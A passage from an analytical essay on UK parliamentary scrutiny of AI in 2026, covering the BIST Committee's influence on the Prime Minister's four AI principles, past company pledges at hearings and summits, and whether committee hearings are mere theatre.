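Burnham's appearance before the Liaison Committee on 30 November is the best evidence that the BIST Committee's work may have reached the top of government. Two of his four principles, on incident reporting and independent checks, address gaps that the committee had identified twelve days earlier. Byrne told him that the principles "echo a lot of the principles that we set out in our report".

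Burnham attributed his intervention to conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and to AISI, which he praised Sunak for founding. He also cited AI-assisted cyber attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre, which had received more such reports in November than in the previous six months combined. He did not mention the committee, but a prime minister has some incentive to present a policy as his own, so his silence does not prove that the committee had no influence. Still, the reasons he gave are strong enough to explain what he did.

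The two sets of proposals also differ on what matters most to the companies. The committee wants Parliament to create powers to demand access to a model and to stop its release, and Burnham's principles include neither. He offered the principles as a basis for international agreement on what he calls a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20. He had said in September that AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda, so he didn't get that idea from the November report. The committee's call for a global convention in 2027 was partly an attempt to shape an existing government plan.

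The hearing clearly affected the timing. Burnham, the Prime Minister, said it "felt right" to start the conversation in front of the committee. On the day of the session, the government published AISI's warning to him, an announcement of the four principles, and a further letter from him on AI, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026). He could have made a speech instead, but then he would not have had to take questions about it from the chairs of other committees.

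### What companies have promised

Companies sometimes announce concessions at hearings. In April 2018 Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the company would label political adverts in Britain and keep them in a public archive by the local elections of May 2019. Facebook introduced the system that autumn. It was already doing the same in the United States, so the hearing probably led it to announce the policy earlier rather than adopt a new one. Enforcement was poor at first. Journalists at Business Insider soon got Facebook to approve test adverts that falsely named Cambridge Analytica as the buyer.

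The AI companies have made no comparable concession. In its account of the 13 October hearing, the BIST Committee mentions disagreement over the rules but no new commitment by any of the four companies. They had little reason to offer one, because the government was not threatening any action that a promise might prevent.

AI developers made their most important safety promises at international summits. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading developers agreed to publish how they would assess and manage severe risks. In August 2025, 60 MPs and peers accused Google of breaking that commitment by taking too long to publish safety information about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The parliamentarians could embarrass the company, but no British body was responsible for deciding whether it had broken the commitment.

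A company's promise to a committee is easier to follow up than a summit pledge, because the transcript records the exact words and who said them, and the committee can call the company back. This helps only if members ask for something they can check later, such as a date by which the company will publish a document, since a general assurance that it takes safety seriously is too vague to check.

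### Are the hearings theatre?

On a sceptical view, hearings let MPs look busy and companies look cooperative while officials and the White House make the decisions. Much of the evidence from 2026 supports this. Diplomacy restored AISI's access, and the government was probably already working on its clause when MPs questioned officials. On 30 November Byrne raised Anthropic's redactions with the Prime Minister, but four days later the company still refused to hand over the missing passages.

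Performance can also do harm, because members who want a clip for the evening news have a reason to provoke witnesses, and witnesses who expect this will prepare to say as little as possible. The hostility that the Institute for Government found between committees and departments makes officials more guarded.

Defenders of hearings can reply that hearings are useful when they get the government to concede facts on the record, even if no minister changes their mind that day. In July, Narayan agreed with Charlie Maynard that Britain could not stop a model's release. Anyone who had read the law already knew this, but a campaigner who said so could be accused of exaggerating. Once a minister had said it on the record, the BIST Committee could treat it as agreed and argue about what to do next. The officials' admission in October was useful for the same reason.

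Publicity is part of how the hearings work. Few people read written statements, and a company can ignore a technical report more easily than a story on the evening news. A committee that avoided all drama would probably attract fewer witnesses and less attention from ministers.

On the evidence so far, hearings have been better at getting the government to state its position than at changing it. Those statements have some value because AI policy has consisted largely of private agreements between officials and companies. But they lose that value if nobody follows them up. Ministers agreed with SITC that AI needed its own law, and have never explained what became of that agreement.
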